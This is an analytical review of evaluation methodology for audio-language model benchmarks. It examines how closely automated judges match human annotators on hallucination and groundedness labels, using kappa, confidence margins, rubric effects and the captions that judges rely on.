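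The judge falls short of the agreement between people by 0.08 in kappa and by 4.2 percentage points. Adding these gaps back gives the human figures:

| | Cohen's kappa | Agreement rate | Disagreements per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and people | 0.797 | 90.1% | 99 |
| People with one another | About 0.88 | 94.3% | 57 |

So the judge disagrees with people about 1.7 times as often as people disagree with one another. Disagreement between people is the natural standard, because some answers are ambiguous under any set of rules and nobody can label them consistently.

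The comparison is fair only if both rows were calculated the same way. Soi and colleagues don't say how many annotators labelled each answer, or how they chose a label when annotators disagreed. If they compared the judge with majority or agreed labels, the judge had an advantage, because such labels contain fewer individual mistakes than one person's labels.

### Other audio judges

Other audio studies have compared a judge with people, though on different tasks. The closest match between the two comes from Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, who tested ways of making models rely more on the recording. To find out which mistakes these methods correct, they had GPT-4o sort wrong answers to multiple-choice questions into four types:

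- The model falsely claims that it received no audio.
- It gives specific evidence for a wrong answer.
- It asserts a wrong answer without evidence.
- It guesses or refuses.

GPT-4o received the question, the answer and whether the answer was right, but not the recording. Six experts independently labelled 300 randomly chosen answers. For Qwen2.5-Omni, kappa was 0.707 between GPT-4o and the experts and 0.712 among the experts. Depending on the type, agreement ranged from 0.62 to 0.87 between GPT-4o and the experts, and from 0.66 to 0.80 among the experts.

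GPT-4o thus agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. The MISHAP-Bench judge falls slightly short of human agreement on its own task, but its kappa is higher than GPT-4o's because the experts' task was harder to agree on. The experts' task is also different in kind, since a reader can usually recognise a guess without knowing anything about the clip. It overlaps with judging groundedness mainly in separating hedged answers from flat assertions.

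Agreement is harder to interpret when the judge gives scores instead of labels. In *AHELM* (2025), a broad benchmark, GPT-4o compares each answer with a reference text and scores its accuracy from 1 to 5. Four people scored 197 answers on the same scale. GPT-4o gave the same score as the human rater 50.8% of the time and came within one point 83.8% of the time.

Only one person rated each answer, so the 50.8% can't be compared with agreement between human raters. The scale probably causes many of the mismatches, because a 3 (mostly accurate, with minor errors or omissions) differs only slightly from a 4 (accurate, with slight room for improvement). GPT-4o was also stricter than the raters, giving full marks to 33 answers compared with their 58.

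The researchers also report a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, of 83.3% in the main text and 83.8% in the appendix. Neither figure matches their published counts, which give about 0.74 with the usual quadratic weights, where the penalty grows with the square of the difference in marks. The 83.8% equals the share of marks within one point, so it may be a copying error. A kappa of 0.74 still indicates fairly good agreement.

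When marks are converted to pass or fail verdicts, agreement depends on the pass mark. On the same counts, GPT-4o and the raters would agree on 87% of verdicts (kappa 0.72) if every answer with at least a 3 passed, but on only 72% (kappa 0.43) if passing required a 4. A groundedness judge applies a very strict standard, since one unsupported detail fails an answer, and agreement on lenient verdicts is weak evidence of agreement on strict ones.

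The human raters in these studies didn't all have the same evidence. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe videos with sound. Their judge, Qwen3-32B, compared each description with reference captions and scored how faithfully it reported the sounds on a scale from 0 to 1, deducting points for invented sounds. It scored the visuals separately. Two graduate students scored 200 of the descriptions after a short introduction to the judge's rubric. They read the same texts as the judge and never saw or heard the videos.

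The judge's marks had a Spearman correlation with the students' of 0.816 for sound and 0.732 for the picture, where 1 means that two raters put the answers in exactly the same order. This is good evidence that the judge reads captions much as a person does. Selvakumar and colleagues had the students rate from text alone so that their task would match the judge's and scale more easily. The correlation therefore can't reveal omissions in the captions. If a caption left out an audible dog, both the students and the judge would mark down a description that mentioned the dog.

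A correlation also doesn't measure constant differences. If the judge had given every description 0.2 less than the students did, the order would be the same and the correlation perfect. The choice of sample may also have raised the correlation. Half of the 200 videos had a mismatched soundtrack, and models describe the sound in these far less accurately. In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 60% for sound on ordinary videos and 23% on mismatched ones. A judge could get part of its correlation just by giving lower marks to descriptions of the mismatched videos.

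*A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gave its judge models and human raters separate evidence. The benchmark tests descriptions of how a person speaks, including accent, pitch, pace and emotion. Three judge models scored each description from 1 to 10 for consistency with the clip's stored metadata, without hearing the speech. The human raters listened to the clips and didn't see the metadata.

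Thirteen people each listened to 100 clips, read two systems' descriptions of each clip and chose the better one. The researchers excluded two others who failed attention checks. The judge panel gave different marks to the two descriptions in 99 of the 100 pairs. In 85.9% of those 99, it gave the higher mark to the description that most listeners preferred (kappa 0.717). Agreement rose steadily with the gap between the panel's marks, from 73.3% for near-ties to 93.3% for the widest gaps. The near-tie figure is 11 pairs out of 15, which could easily be chance. The researchers deliberately included many close pairs, so agreement on typical pairs may be higher than 85.9%.

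Two listeners chose the same description only 67.3% of the time, when coin flips would give 50%. It is fairer to compare the panel with how often one listener sided with the majority, because the majority vote of thirteen people cancels out a lot of individual variation. The 67.3% implies that a listener did so at most about 81% of the time on average, so the panel was probably about as good as a typical listener, or slightly better.

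The study has an important gap, though, because its listeners didn't test the judges' mark for hallucination. They tested a separate mark for consistency with the metadata, which Chandra and colleagues call groundedness, and the two marks were almost unrelated across models. In another experiment, the researchers wrote false descriptions softened with phrases such as "may suggest". The groundedness mark fell by more than seven points out of ten, but the hallucination mark wasn't consistently severe. Choosing the better of two descriptions is also easier than deciding whether either contains anything invented.

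| Study | Judge's task | Human sample | What the raters had | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soi and colleagues | Grounded or hallucinated | 1,000 answers, seven annotators | Recording, question, answer, description and rubric | 90.1%, kappa 0.797 |
| Lin and colleagues | Type of error | 300 answers, six experts | Not stated | Kappa 0.707 for one model; 85.0% and 93.5% for two others |
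| *AHELM* | Accuracy, from 1 to 5 | 197 answers, four raters | The judge's scoring rubric; access to recordings not stated | Same mark 50.8%; within one mark 83.8% |
| Selvakumar and colleagues | Faithfulness to the sound, from 0 to 1 | 200 descriptions, two students | Text only | Spearman 0.816 |
| Chandra and colleagues | Consistency with metadata, from 1 to 10 | 100 pairs of descriptions, thirteen listeners | Recording and both descriptions | 85.9%, kappa 0.717 |

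The kappas in the table are close to the 0.765–0.873 that Gosai and colleagues found for single criteria. They don't show which judge is best, because the tasks vary in difficulty and the annotators vary in consistency.

### When one label is rare

For two of their three models, Lin and colleagues report the plain agreement rate instead of kappa: 85.0% for DeSTA2.5-Audio and 93.5% for Audio Flamingo 3. They consider kappa uninformative for these models because nearly all the errors are of one type.

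These rates are also hard to interpret. In the full results, GPT-4o classed 99.5% of Audio Flamingo 3's errors as assertions without evidence. If the labelled answers had a similar mix, the 93.5% shows little more than how often the experts chose that label, and a program that gave every error that label would have done about as well.

Kappa is sensitive to the mix of labels because chance agreement rises as one label becomes more common. If both raters give one label to a share p of the answers, then:

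chance agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The table applies this to the 90.1% agreement of the MISHAP-Bench judge.

| Split between the two labels | Chance agreement | Kappa at 90.1% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 70:30 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 80:20 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 90:10 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 95:5 | 0.905 | −0.04 |

MISHAP-Bench is near the top of this table, with a kappa of 0.797 and 90.1% agreement. If the judge and the annotators used the two labels in similar proportions, these figures imply that the labels were split about 58:42. That fits the full results, in which the ten models hallucinate in 56% of their answers on average. Neither label is therefore rare enough to distort the overall kappa.

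The low kappa on a 90:10 split reflects a real weakness in the judge. If a person and a judge each label 900 of 1,000 answers hallucinated and 100 grounded, and they disagree on 100, then they agree on 850 hallucinated answers and only 50 grounded ones. The judge has labelled as hallucinated half of the answers that the person considers grounded. The 90% agreement rate hides this, so dropping kappa for skewed labels removes a useful warning. Reporting agreement separately for each label would be more informative. In this example, it is 94% for hallucinated answers and 50% for grounded ones.

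Label skew still matters within parts of MISHAP-Bench. Qwen2.5-Omni hallucinates in only 1.4% of its answers about unknowable provenance, while MiMo-Audio does so in 95.2% of its answers about invented sources. If people's labels matched these rates, a judge that passed every answer in the first group and failed every answer in the second would agree with people 96.9% of the time on equal numbers from each group. Its kappa would be 0.94 across the two groups combined but 0 within either one.

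The real judge reads the answers, so it surely does better than this. But a judge can raise its kappa on a mixed sample by predicting which questions usually cause hallucinations, as well as by detecting them in individual answers. Soi and colleagues report agreement for the whole sample, not for each model or strategy, so their figure doesn't separate the two skills.

### How much could be chance

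A sample of answers gives only an estimate of how often the judge and people would agree on all of them. The usual 95% margin for an agreement rate is:

margin = 1.96 × √(agreement rate × (1 − agreement rate) ÷ number of answers)

| Labelled answers | Margin at 90.1% agreement | Range | Approximate margin for kappa, with labels split 58:42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±4.1 points | 86.0–94.2% | ±0.08 |
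| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | 88.2–92.0% | ±0.04 |

With 1,000 answers, the estimate for MISHAP-Bench is fairly precise. The judge seems to agree with people somewhat less than they agree with one another, and the 4.2-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, provided that most of the answers had at least two human labels.

With 200 answers, a difference of a few percentage points means little. The AHA-Eval judge's 92.4% can't be distinguished from 90.1% on a sample that size, and its task was also easier. Chandra and colleagues tested their panel on 99 pairs and give an interval of 77.8% to 91.9% for its 85.9%, so its true agreement with the listeners could be much higher or lower than 85.9%.

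The formula assumes that the answers are independent. If several answers concern the same clip and its description is wrong, the judge may misjudge all of them, and the true margin will be wider. The formula also leaves out any advantage that came from how the team built the judge.

### Labels used twice

Held-out validation is the usual way to avoid such an advantage. Researchers set aside some labelled answers, develop the judge without looking at them, and use them only to test the finished version. Otherwise, they may write rules that suit the peculiarities of the answers they studied.

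Soi and colleagues used the annotated answers to revise the rubrics and the judge prompt and to supply the worked examples. They give the final agreement for "the annotated subset" and don't report a held-out set, so the 90.1% agreement appears to come from answers they had already used to develop the judge.

Including the worked examples themselves in the test has almost no effect on the agreement rate. Each of the two prompts contains six, so the judge was shown the human verdicts for at most 12 of the 1,000 answers. If it matched people on all 12, leaving them out would lower its agreement from 90.1% to 90.0%.

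The revisions to the rubrics and the judge prompt could matter more. If none of the improvement since the first versions carried over to new answers, the judge would probably agree with people on about 86% or 87% of them. Agreement could be even lower, because the team may have used the labels in writing the first versions too.

Most of the improvement probably carries over to new answers. The team changed general instructions, and a page of rules can't store 1,000 verdicts the way a model trained on them might. A rule such as "A hedge is not a withdrawal" should be as useful for a new answer as for the one that prompted it. Agreement on new answers may well be only a point or two below 90.1%, but this is a guess, because the team didn't test the instructions on a held-out set.

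The team's labels for 2,000 answers from AHa-Bench and HalluAudio could provide part of the missing test. The description of the revision process doesn't mention these labels. If the team didn't use them to revise the judge, they are in effect held out. But Soi and colleagues compare only the overall hallucination rates on these answers. An agreement rate and a kappa would be much more informative, though still not conclusive, because the two benchmarks mostly elicit short replies, which are easier to judge.

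A clean test on MISHAP-Bench itself needs new labels, because the team has already studied the old ones. With 300 new answers, the margin of error would be about ±3.4 points, which is too wide to detect a drop of one or two points but narrow enough to rule out a very large one.

The listening study by Chandra and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because the votes couldn't have influenced the judges' marks. The researchers chose the pairs of descriptions by the gap between those marks, so the marks must have existed before anyone voted.

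### Annotators who could read the rubric

The MISHAP-Bench annotators and the judge read the same audio description and rubric, so an error in either text can lead them to the same wrong verdict. If a rubric gave the wrong date for the Nagasaki bombing, an annotator who trusted it would fail a correct answer, and the judge would probably do the same. Their shared mistake would then count as agreement.

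The annotators could catch some errors in the descriptions by playing the clips, but not all. Soi and colleagues don't say how often the annotators did this, and reading a description is much quicker. Listening may not have helped much with some music, since someone who has never studied the mridangam would probably have to trust the stroke labels.

Sharing a rubric also makes people agree more with one another. The small gap between the judge's agreement with people and people's agreement with one another shows that the judge applies a given rubric nearly as consistently as a person. It is weak evidence that the rubrics are right, because a faulty rubric could raise both figures.

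Annotators need a definition of hallucination. Otherwise, one person might fail every refusal and another pass them all, and their disagreements would not be evidence about the judge. But the definition doesn't have to include the right verdict for a particular question, and a rubric such as "Hallucinated if the answer reports meowing" comes close to doing so.

It isn't clear which version of the rubrics the annotators saw. Soi and colleagues write that they collected the labels first and used them to improve the rubrics, but the annotation tool already showed a rubric for each question. If that was an early version, it would have influenced the annotators towards the earlier wording, which would make the rise in agreement across the three versions, from 86.4% to 90.1%, more impressive. If the annotators saw the final version, or revised their labels after seeing it, part of the rise could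 come from the annotators and the judge reading the same rubric.

Researchers could measure how much the rubric matters by having a second group of annotators listen to the clips with only the definition and the question. Their agreement with one another and with the judge would probably be lower than the published figures. The 67.3% agreement between listeners in the speaking-style study is a poor guide to how large the drop would be, because whether a voice sounds confident is far more subjective than whether a cat meows.

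### The case for the judge as an approximation

Soi and colleagues acknowledge that their judge doesn't fully match people, but argue that it is reliable "as an approximation to human groundedness assessment on the annotated subset". They point out that agreement rose as they improved the judge, both as a percentage and after correction for chance, and stayed high under every wording they tried. The judge's hallucination rates also stay close to people's whether people find few hallucinations, as on the older benchmarks, or many, so it isn't simply lenient.

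The claim is well supported on the annotated answers. A kappa near 0.8 on an almost even split is far above chance, and the remaining gap between the judge and people is modest. Extending the claim to the other 119,000 or so answers means assuming that the revised instructions work as well on answers the team hasn't read, and that the rubrics are mostly right. The first assumption is plausible because the instructions are general. The second is harder to assess because the annotators read the rubrics as they worked, which may have made them less likely to notice faults in them.

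## On which answers do judges and people disagree?

The MISHAP-Bench judge and the annotators gave different labels to about 99 of the 1,000 answers. Soi and colleagues don't publish a breakdown of these disagreements, so readers can't tell how many came from the judge's mistakes and how many from the rubrics, the audio descriptions or the annotators. The cause affects how to improve the judge, because a stronger model might stop misapplying a clear rubric but would still have no information about a sound that the description leaves out.

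Researchers who read through disagreements between judges and people on other benchmarks found criteria that were too narrow or too loose, wrong reference answers, mistakes by the judge, and answers on which people also disagree with each other. Judges that grade answers about audio from a text description can also disagree with people because listeners hear sounds that the description doesn't mention.

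### Annotators who never saw the rubric

*Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) compared a judge that used rubrics with annotators who hadn't seen them. The benchmark contains 893 requests that call for particular kinds of output, such as a spoken recipe or a video of a crochet pattern. The five models in the main test rarely produced the right kind of output, and none produced any audio. To get enough material to grade, the team gave three models tools for generating images, audio and video.

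The study therefore tests how clips generated by models are graded, not how answers about recordings are graded. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, graded each output against one human-written criterion at a time. An output counted as correct only if it fully met every criterion. The annotators saw the whole response, marked each kind of output as correct or incorrect, and gave a short reason.

| Kind of output | Scott's pi | Agreement rate | Outputs graded |
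|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0.45 | 73.6% | 284 |
| Text | 0.34 | 70.9% | 519 |
| Video | 0.31 | 74.4% | 281 |
| Image | 0.28 | 66.5% | 415 |
| All | 0.41 | 70.8% | 1,499 |

Scott's pi has the same formula as Cohen's kappa, but it estimates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled labels instead of each rater's own proportions. For audio, the published figures imply chance agreement of about 0.52, which gives a pi of (0.736 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.45. Video has a higher agreement rate but a lower pi because its labels were more unevenly distributed.

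The 70.8% agreement rate is far below the 90.1% for MISHAP-Bench. Hiding the rubric from the annotators may account for some of the gap, but the tasks are too different to say how much. The strict pass mark explains little of the gap, since the best alternative raised agreement only to 73.2%. Patel and colleagues don't report how often two people agreed on the same output, so part of the disagreement could be ordinary variation between people.

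To find out what went wrong, they read 20 disagreements in each direction. They describe the kinds they found without giving exact counts.

When the judge rejected an output that the annotator had accepted, the judge was sometimes wrong. In one case it counted three paragraphs in a text that had two paragraphs and a title. A few other cases were matters of opinion. Most of the rest arose because it is hard to write criteria for a request that people can satisfy in several ways. The old piano rubric was too narrow in the same way, because it did not allow the answer "I cannot identify a violin technique".

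In some cases where the judge accepted an output that the annotator had rejected, the judge again made a plain mistake, such as taking a 30-second audio file to be 20 seconds long. But in most cases, the request was to edit an image or video, and the judge accepted a result that strayed from the original even though it had the original to compare.

A likely explanation is that the criteria were too loose. The guidelines ruled out any criterion that a grader could check only by looking at the input, such as "Preserves the perspective of the original." An edited picture could therefore meet every criterion and still be a poor edit.

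The annotators' instructions also made some disagreements unavoidable. If a model's audio and video were each fine but didn't match, an annotator could mark either one as incorrect. The judge graded each output separately, so it couldn't detect the mismatch.

### Plain mistakes and borderline cases

Different judges tend to make different mistakes. For *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark that tests how well models remember facts about a user, a linguist classified the errors of two judge models. POLLUX made 77 errors, on 5.0% of the questions, and DeepSeek-R1 made 96, on 6.2%. In 19 of its errors, POLLUX marked a correct answer as incomplete, and in another 19 it classed a wrong answer as one that gave too much information. POLLUX, the Russian judge, was generally too strict about missing or extra details, while DeepSeek-R1, the English one, more often overrated answers whose meaning was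 wrong.

If a team revises its rubrics by studying one judge's disagreements with people, the changes may not suit another judge. Broadening a rubric might correct a strict judge but lead a permissive one to accept invented details. Soi and colleagues say that their design isn't tied to a particular judge model, but they report agreement only for Qwen3.8-27B. Another model using the same rubrics might agree with people less often.

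A judge's mistakes can also depend on which model wrote the answer. In *CulturalRiddles*, two judges were lenient towards the strongest models. Both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of the rejected answers from GPT-5.5. Strong models' wrong answers may sound more plausible. If the same happens with audio, a judge would be most likely to miss hallucinations in the models that score highest on the benchmark.

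Many disagreements are over borderline cases. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) studies what language models make up about their users. A judge and a human annotator classified about 400 claims as grounded, reasonable inference, stereotype or fabricated. They disagreed on 41, and in 29 of those cases they chose neighbouring classes. One claim was that a user drank coffee in coffee houses, although the user had said nothing about cafés. The annotator called it fabricated and the judge called it a stereotype.

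Thirteen of the 41 disagreements were between those two classes. They would disappear on a two-label scale, because both classes cover unsupported claims. Other disagreements would look more serious if a benchmark counted inferences as hallucinations. In one case, a user had spent a morning getting the lighting right for a video, and a model claimed that the user thought lighting could make or break the viewer's experience. The annotator called this grounded, and the judge called it a reasonable inference. A breakdown of the MISHAP-Bench disagreements would need to separate such borderline cases, like the inference that someone is at the door when the bell rings, from cases where a judge accepts an invented detail, such as a cat.

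### Wrong stored answers

When a reference answer is wrong, a judge and a person who both rely on it can agree on the wrong verdict. To avoid this, annotators need a way to report a problem with the question separately from their verdict on the answer.

In *ORCA*, Sedláček, Barahona and colleagues (2025) collected 9,663 ratings of 3,699 answers that 15 audio models gave to questions from three benchmarks. The annotators read the question, the stored answer, the model's answer and a short explanation by Gemini 2.5 Flash of how the recording supported the stored answer. For speech, they also had a transcript. They could play the recording if the text wasn't enough.

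They rated each answer's correctness from 1 (not correct) to 5 (the same meaning as the stored answer, in a short and precise form). An unnecessarily long answer could lose at most one mark. They could also flag problems, including these:

| Problem | Questions flagged, out of 2,256 |
|---|---|
| The question is unclear or incomplete | 367 |
| The text isn't enough, so the annotator had to listen | 587 |
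| The stored answer is wrong or incomplete | 328 |

Other flags were for questions that an annotator couldn't judge even after listening, or lacked the expertise to judge.

Six experts then reviewed the flagged questions. In the first two benchmarks, which have 1,000 questions each, they corrected 73 stored answers, or 3.7%. Each faulty answer affects the grade of every model that answers the question. Nesterenko and colleagues also traced some of their judge's apparent errors to two faulty reference entries.

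The experts' review also led the team to discard ratings for questions with serious problems. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82 for the ratings they kept, but only 0.59 for those they discarded from the first two benchmarks. Alpha is calculated as:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement compares ratings of the same answer, and chance disagreement compares ratings paired at random from the whole collection. For marks on a scale, researchers often square the difference, so a 1 and a 5 disagree 16 times as much as a 4 and a 5. An alpha of 0.82 means that ratings of the same answer disagree only 18% as much as randomly paired ratings. Alpha also works when answers have different numbers of ratings, as they did here, averaging about 2.6 each.

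Annotators could have used the optional notes field in the MISHAP-Bench annotation tool to report a faulty rubric, but Soi and colleagues don't say whether anyone did.

### Answers that divide people

Even on the questions that Sedláček and colleagues kept, people sometimes gave opposite ratings. Variance measures how spread out the ratings are, based on each rating's squared distance from the average. Among answers with at least two ratings, about 14% had a variance of 1 or more, and about 4% had a variance of 3 or more.

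| Question | Stored answer | Model's answer, in brief | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the barber understand English? | No | Yes, he responds to the instructions | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 |
| Which clave pattern (a rhythm in Latin American music) does the recording contain? | 3-2 rumba clave | A simple clave pattern | 1, 1, 3, 5 |
| What did the rabbit step on? | Concrete ground | The recording doesn't say | 1, 1, 1, 5 |
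| Which sound lasts longest? | Mechanisms | Silence | 1, 1, 5 |
| Which geometrical instrument makes the sound? | Scale | Ruler | 1, 3, 5 |

Sedláček and colleagues treat these as genuine disagreements. That seems right for the answer about the barber, because listeners have to infer from the conversation what he understands, but it is less convincing for the last two answers. The explanation that came with the final question describes the object as a "scale (ruler)", so the rating of 1 is probably a slip. The 5 for "silence" may also be a slip, since a mechanical hum runs through nearly the whole clip.

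The disagreements over the clave and the rabbit seem to be about how much credit a vague answer or a refusal deserves. A definition of groundedness would settle much of this, because neither is a hallucination. People may therefore disagree less often about groundedness than about correctness, though they would still disagree about inferences like the one about the barber.

When raters disagree about an answer, a judge can't agree with all of them. A mark of 1 on the barber answer would match three of the five raters, the most any mark could match. The same limit may explain why judges and listeners agreed least on near-ties in the speaking-style study.

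### Using predicted disagreement to find faulty questions

An average rating doesn't show how much people disagreed. When the stored answer was "equestrian coach-rider", five people rated the response "They are a coach and a student" 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Four people rated a vague description of a sound's texture 1, 3, 3 and 5. The averages are close, at 3.2 and 3.0, but the variances are 0.2 and 2.7.

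Sedláček and colleagues trained small language models to predict both the average rating and the spread. An ORCA model reads the same kinds of text as the annotators but doesn't receive the recording. In the version that the team recommends, it gives each mark k from 1 to 5 a probability pₖ, from which the team calculates:

average: μ = Σ k × pₖ

variance: σ² = Σ pₖ × (k − μ)²

For example, if the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to a mark of 1, 0.2 to a 3 and 0.4 to a 5, the predicted average is 3 and the predicted variance is 3.2. If it assigns 0.1 to a 2, 0.8 to a 3 and 0.1 to a 4, the average is still 3 but the variance is only 0.2.

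The ORCA models learned first from ratings by other language models and then from human ratings. On new questions from the first two benchmarks, the best models' predicted average ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the human averages. On the third benchmark, which was held out of training, the correlation was 0.85. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an ordinary judge, had correlations of 0.90 and 0.84, so the much smaller ORCA models did about as well.

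The predicted spread is less accurate. In a test with eight audio models left out of training, predicted and actual spread correlated significantly for seven, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.74. Some of the error comes from the human ratings, because three or four ratings give only a rough idea of how much people disagree.

Even so, the predictions helped to find faulty questions. Reviewers had flagged 136 of 384 questions from the third benchmark. The ORCA model had no access to these flags, but its median predicted variance was 0.59 for the flagged questions and 0.38 for the others. Checking only questions with a predicted variance above 0.38 would skip half of the unflagged ones and catch more than half of the flagged ones. This would help a team decide what to check first, but it wouldn't replace a full review.

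It would also miss errors that give people no reason to disagree. If a doorbell rings three times and both the stored answer and its explanation say two, annotators who trust the text will all mark "three" as wrong, so an accurate prediction of their ratings would show almost no spread. Disagreement between judge models would miss these errors too. It is still a warning sign that is easy to obtain, since the people who graded *CulturalRiddles* also disagreed more often where the judges did.

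### Birdsong behind a creaking door

Soi and colleagues give "A wooden door creaks slowly as it opens" as an example of an informative description. Suppose the clip also contains faint birdsong, a question asks how the metal gate sounds as it opens, and a model replies, "It's a wooden door, not a metal gate. It creaks slowly, and a bird is singing outside."

| Claim | Description | Recording |
|---|---|---|
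| The object is a wooden door | Supports the claim | Supports the claim |
| It creaks slowly | Supports the claim | Supports the claim |
| A bird is singing outside | Doesn't mention a bird | Contains birdsong |

An annotator who plays the clip hears the bird and labels the answer grounded. The judge must check every claim against the description, finds no support for the bird, and labels the answer hallucinated. This is a false alarm, even though the judge followed its instructions.

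Under a more lenient rule, the judge would accept any sound that the description doesn't contradict. It would pass the birdsong, but also an invented dog bark. Suppose that 100 answers each mention one sound missing from the description, and 30 of those sounds are real. The strict rule wrongly fails those 30 answers, while the lenient rule wrongly passes the other 70. Rewording the rubric can't reliably separate real sounds from invented ones, because the descriptions don't record which of the missing sounds are real.

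Other benchmarks use the strict rule. For AudioCapBench, Qiu and colleagues tell the judge to penalise sounds "not present in the references". In one case, the judge prompt from Selvakumar and colleagues treats birds, rustling and wind as hallucinated because the reference caption doesn't mention them. *Omni-Captioner* (2025) tests detailed descriptions of video with sound. It lists invented content unrelated to the clip as a type of hallucination that it can't measure reliably, because some details missing from the reference are really in the clip.

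Captions often leave out many of the sounds in a clip. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of Multi-Event Audio Grounding in Audio LLMs*, Lee, Jung and Lee (2026) extracted the sound events from human-written captions for about 71,000 everyday clips. For three-quarters of the clips, the captions yielded only one or two events, not counting rare kinds of sound. The captions typically describe the most noticeable sounds, so many of the recordings probably contain others.

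Lee and colleagues asked models about sounds that were supposedly absent from a clip, and counted a yes as an error. They chose the sounds by comparing event names, not by listening. The error rate was about eight percentage points higher for clips with five captioned events than for clips with one. They attribute the rise to the difficulty of busy recordings. But busy recordings may also contain more sounds that the captions omit, in which case some of the answers counted as errors were correct.

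Annotators in the study by Sedláček and colleagues reported having to listen for 31% of the questions from the first two benchmarks but only 4% of those from the third. The difference suggests that whether text is sufficient depends heavily on how it was written. These rates also cover explanations that were vague or uninformative, so they don't show how often a sound was missing.

In MISHAP-Bench, false alarms of this kind should mainly affect context questions, because the judge excuses mishearing on knowledge questions. The risk also depends on the type of description, since a transcript is good evidence of what a speaker said but leaves out a cough or passing traffic. The number of disagreements may understate the problem, because an annotator who doesn't play the clip will reject the birdsong just as the judge does.

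### What better rubrics can fix

| Cause of disagreement | Can a better rubric remove it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion too narrow or too loose | Yes | Testing the rubric on varied answers |
| Wrong stored answer | Only if someone first corrects the fact | Letting annotators flag faulty questions |
| Plain judge mistake | Sometimes, by making each criterion simpler | A stronger judge, or a program for things like clip length |
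| Audible detail missing from the description | No | A fuller description, or access to the recording |
| Answer that divides people | Only if the split comes from an unclear rule | Several ratings, with the spread reported |

The final revision of the MISHAP-Bench rubrics removed only about eight disagreements per 1,000 answers. Revision may therefore have already fixed most of the faulty criteria, and a larger share of the disagreements that remain may be ones that rubrics can't fix. Soi and colleagues could check this by replaying the clips for the 99 or so remaining disagreements and sorting them by cause. At five minutes each, that would take one person about eight hours.

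## Would a judge that hears the recording do better?

An audio-capable judge receives the recording, so it could check a claim about birdsong even when the description doesn't mention birdsong. It could also check details that captions and transcripts rarely include, such as whether a speaker sounds hesitant. Soi and colleagues suggest audio-capable judges and richer descriptions as future ways to give the judge more complete evidence.

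A judge that can process audio is a large audio-language model, so it has the same weaknesses as the models it would grade. On MISHAP-Bench's context questions about music and everyday sounds, all ten tested models hallucinated in more than half of their answers. They may still work as judges, because checking a stated claim can be easier than answering a question designed to mislead. But researchers should test how well a judge perceives audio before trusting it over a caption.

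Most tests so far have given these judges other tasks, such as choosing between two captions, comparing voices or picking the better of two spoken replies. These tests are indirect evidence of how well the judges assess groundedness, and some are more relevant than others.

### Spotting a wrong noun

*BRACE* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that score captions, has the closest test to judging hallucination. The scorer hears a clip of everyday sound and has to pick the original human-written caption over a copy in which GPT-4o replaced one noun. The altered caption still makes sense but has a different meaning. In one pair, a woman laughing loudly became a man laughing loudly. The test has 10,315 such pairs for 2,027 clips.

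Guo and colleagues compared two kinds of scorer. Audio-language models heard the clip, read both captions and chose one. CLAP models, which don't write text, convert the clip and each caption into vectors, and the caption whose vector points in the more similar direction to the clip's wins:

similarity = (audio vector · caption vector) ÷ (length of audio vector × length of caption vector)

| Scorer | F1 score, out of 100 |
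|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio-Preview | 96.4 |
| Best of four CLAP models | 88.3 |
| Weakest of four CLAP models | 84.4 |
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 77.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 76.2 |
| LTU | 61.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct | 59.5 |
| GAMA | 18.8 |

GAMA did so badly because it picked the first caption in about 87% of pairs, whatever the clip contained. The other models' scores depended heavily on the prompt. Audio Flamingo 2 scored 76.2 with the simplest prompt and 0.7 with the most detailed one, under which it almost always chose the first caption. GPT-4o-Audio ranged from 79.8 to 98.6 across prompts. A judge that hears the recording may therefore do badly with a prompt as long as the ones in MISHAP-Bench.

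The 96.4 shows that a strong audio model can often tell which of two nouns fits a clip. Judging an answer is harder, because the judge sees only one version and has to work out which word is in doubt. The swapped nouns also came from human captions, so they mostly test sounds that a person found worth mentioning, rather than faint ones such as a dog behind a doorbell. The CLAP models tended to overlook background sounds such as traffic. GPT-4o-Audio may also have had an advantage because a closely related model wrote the wrong captions, and it might have recognised some of them from the wording alone.

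Guo and colleagues also tried adding a reference caption. This raised the best CLAP model's score from 88.3 to 95.9, nearly level with GPT-4o-Audio. Part of that gain would be automatic if the reference was sometimes the correct caption itself. Among the audio-language models, Qwen2-Audio-Instruct rose from 59.5 to 79.0, but Audio Flamingo 2 fell from 76.2 to 56.3. Some models mistakenly chose the reference as the better caption.

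### Comparing voices and ranking systems

In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied how best to prompt an audio model to judge speech. They gave GPT-4o-Audio pairs of clips and asked, for example, which clip had faster speech, whether both had the same speaker, or which sounded more natural. Each of the six tasks had about 200 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right.

| Setup | Average accuracy |
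|---|---|
| Two clips supplied separately | 60.2% |
| The same, with four worked examples | 60.2% |
| Four examples joined into one recording, test clips separate | 59.2% |
| Two test clips joined into one recording, no examples | 65.4% |
| Test clips and four examples joined | 66.9% |
| People | 76.2% |

With the basic setup, GPT-4o-Audio was no better than chance at comparing pronunciation or speaking rate. Most of the improvement came from joining the two clips being compared. Adding examples as well helped slightly, but joining the examples alone didn't help. A groundedness judge grades a single answer and has only one clip, so this technique may help it little.

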